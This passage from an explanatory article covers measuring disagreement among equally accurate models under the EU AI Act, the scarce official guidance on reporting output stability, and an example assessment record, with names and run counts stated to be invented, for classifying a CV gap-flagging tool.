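This is harder for a company with hundreds of products, because its lawyers can't read two drafts for each one. Many of its labels will get little human judgment, so the company has to rely more on their stability, despite its limits.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The objection from arbitrariness can also be based on the Act's text. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) consider people affected by high-risk systems, such as a job applicant whom one model would reject but an equally accurate model would invite to interview. They argue that a provider should report more than its system's overall accuracy.

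Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act requires providers to address performance for individuals, and that disagreement among comparable models is a suitable measure of it. They cite Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently. In its request for technical standards, the Commission defines accuracy as the capability to perform the intended task, which is broader than the share of correct answers. The Act also requires technical documentation to cover accuracy "for specific persons", and instructions for use to include similar information "when appropriate".

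This reading is open to challenge because both provisions refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", and the paper's quotations leave out the last four words. A provider could reasonably argue that separate accuracy figures for men and women, or for different age groups, are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues present their measure as one possible way to comply, and accept that having users check it for every affected person goes beyond what the Act requires of users. They wrote before the July amendments, which left the quoted passages unchanged.

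To calculate the measure, they collect models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If n₁ of these models answer "yes" in a case x and n₀ answer "no", the conflict ratio is

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀).

If 200 models split 140 to 60 over an applicant, the conflict ratio is 0.30. The ratio ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of cases whose conflict ratio is above δ. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants have a ratio of 0, 12 have 0.1 and 8 have 0.45. The ambiguity is then 20% at a threshold of 0 and 8% at a threshold of 0.4.

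Nobody can train every comparable model, so the researchers retrained a limited number with different settings and samples of the training data. For small decision trees, they could check this method against a complete list of comparable trees. On data about criminal reoffending, 500 retrained trees gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, and the complete list of more than two million did so for 52%. In other experiments, the researchers missed many of the conflicts when they changed only the settings.

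The results also depend on the margin of accuracy within which models count as comparable. In an experiment on predicting employment, the best model was right 77.6% of the time and the margin was ten percentage points, so a model that was right only 67.6% of the time counted as comparable. Some of the conflict may therefore have come from models that no provider would choose.

The formula is easy to apply to a language model, where fourteen answers of "exempt" and six of "high-risk" also give a conflict ratio of 0.30. But those twenty answers come from one model and differ because of chance during the run, whereas retrained classifiers differ because of choices made in building them. Comparing different configurations of a language model is closer to the original idea, and Yorke's eight configurations had similar accuracy. A company classifying products under the AI Act will rarely have enough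 products with known labels to check whether its own configurations do too. Without that check, an answer that differs from the rest might come from a bad prompt.

In the result about training data, the retrained classifiers looked too unanimous because the training data was held fixed. All the prompts that a company tries on one language model also share the same training, so a conflict ratio of zero across prompts is weak evidence that a case is easy.

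The legal argument applies least here. It concerns how well high-risk systems perform for the people they affect, so it would apply to the CV tool if the tool is high-risk, but probably not to the model that helped classify it. As good practice, a company could still use conflict ratios to choose which classifications to send to a lawyer.

### What official documents expect

Companies will find little official guidance on how to report the stability of their models. Yorke analysed 37 documents relevant to AI in public services, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Both the UK bodies and the EU institutions expect organisations to test AI outputs before use, monitor them and test again after changes. Yorke found no common statistic for reporting how much answers vary between repeated runs.

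Some of the UK documents recommend particular checks. A guide by several national audit offices suggests running the same prompt several times. A testing framework for the public sector suggests looking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts, and its example of a pass mark is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test for consistent performance, using metrics and thresholds that they choose themselves and fix in advance.

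An organisation could therefore run a prompt three times, get three matching answers and truthfully report that it had followed the advice, even though three runs are often too few to reveal that the model's answers vary.

Leaving these choices open may be reasonable. Yorke notes that organisations know their own tasks best, and a pass mark suitable for sorting letters would be too low for deciding which safety rules apply. But everyone could report the number of runs and the count for each label with little effort, even if their pass marks differ.

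Yorke's sample concerns public bodies, and much of it therefore doesn't apply to a private company. It also leaves out guidance from individual EU countries. Yorke coded the documents with AI assistance and checked every entry, but reports no comparison with a second human coder. The documents can't show what organisations do in practice.

A UK template for public transparency records allows an organisation to leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, so a later reader might be unable to find out which model produced an answer. Yorke proposes a short assurance record that lists the model version and configuration, the cases tested and excluded, the labels that changed, the person responsible and anything left untested. Nobody has yet tested whether such a record improves scrutiny.

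### A record for the CV tool

An argument against the exemption does less damage if the company has answered it than if the company seems to have missed it, which is a reason to keep the dissenting outputs. A cautious lawyer might advise against keeping them because they would give a regulator ready-made arguments, but the regulator could probably think of those arguments anyway. The advice makes more sense for outputs that nobody has read, because a record of ignored warnings could look worse than no record. Someone therefore has to read the dissenting outputs before the company files them.

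The record below could serve as the assessment that Article 6(4) requires. It continues the earlier example, after the product team has confirmed that recruiters can't sort or hide applicants by the flag. The people, dates of events and run counts are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Not high-risk. The tool analyses job applications, which is a listed use, but performs a narrow procedural task under Article 6(3)(a). Signed on 4 December 2026, before the first sale. |
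| Facts | Version 1.0 puts job dates from CVs into a table and flags gaps longer than six months. It does not score or rank applicants. On 1 December the product lead confirmed in writing that recruiters cannot sort, filter or hide applicants by the flag. Manual, brochure and screenshots attached. |
| Legal text and date | AI Act, consolidated version of 27 July 2026. Commission draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, not yet final. Copies of both saved. |
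| Model version | Name and file hash of an open-weight model on the company's own server, with the software version, GPU type and settings (temperature 1, batch-invariant mode). |
| Prompts | Five phrasings, written before the first run. Full text and all attached documents saved. |
| All runs | 60 runs: five phrasings with seeds 1 to 4, on three versions of the facts. Documents as supplied: 14 exempt, 6 high-risk. With the confirmed fact: 17 and 3. With the opposite fact: 2 and 18. Every output saved. |
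| Dissenting outputs | With the confirmed fact, one output wrongly assumed that the tool ranks applicants. Two argued that a gap interests recruiters only for what it suggests about a person, so the flag evaluates people and may be profiling. |
| Reviewer | Anna Keller, in-house lawyer, who read all three dissenting outputs and the strongest output for the exemption. Two colleagues also reviewed the file. One disagrees, and a note of the disagreement is attached. |
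| Reasons | The flag reports a calculation on dates, using one fixed threshold and no comment. Every applicant stays in the table, in the same order. The closest official example is the exempt software that checks professional accreditations. The strongest contrary point is that the flag draws attention to gaps in a way that a plain table does not. It does not outweigh the other reasons, because the recruiter still has to decide what, if anything, a gap means. |
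| Not tested | How often this model is right about similar products, and whether other models agree with it. |
| Reopen if | Recruiters gain a way to filter by the flag, the brochure starts to mention reliability, the company sells the tool with a ranking program, the final guidelines change the relevant examples, or an authority or court decides a similar case. |
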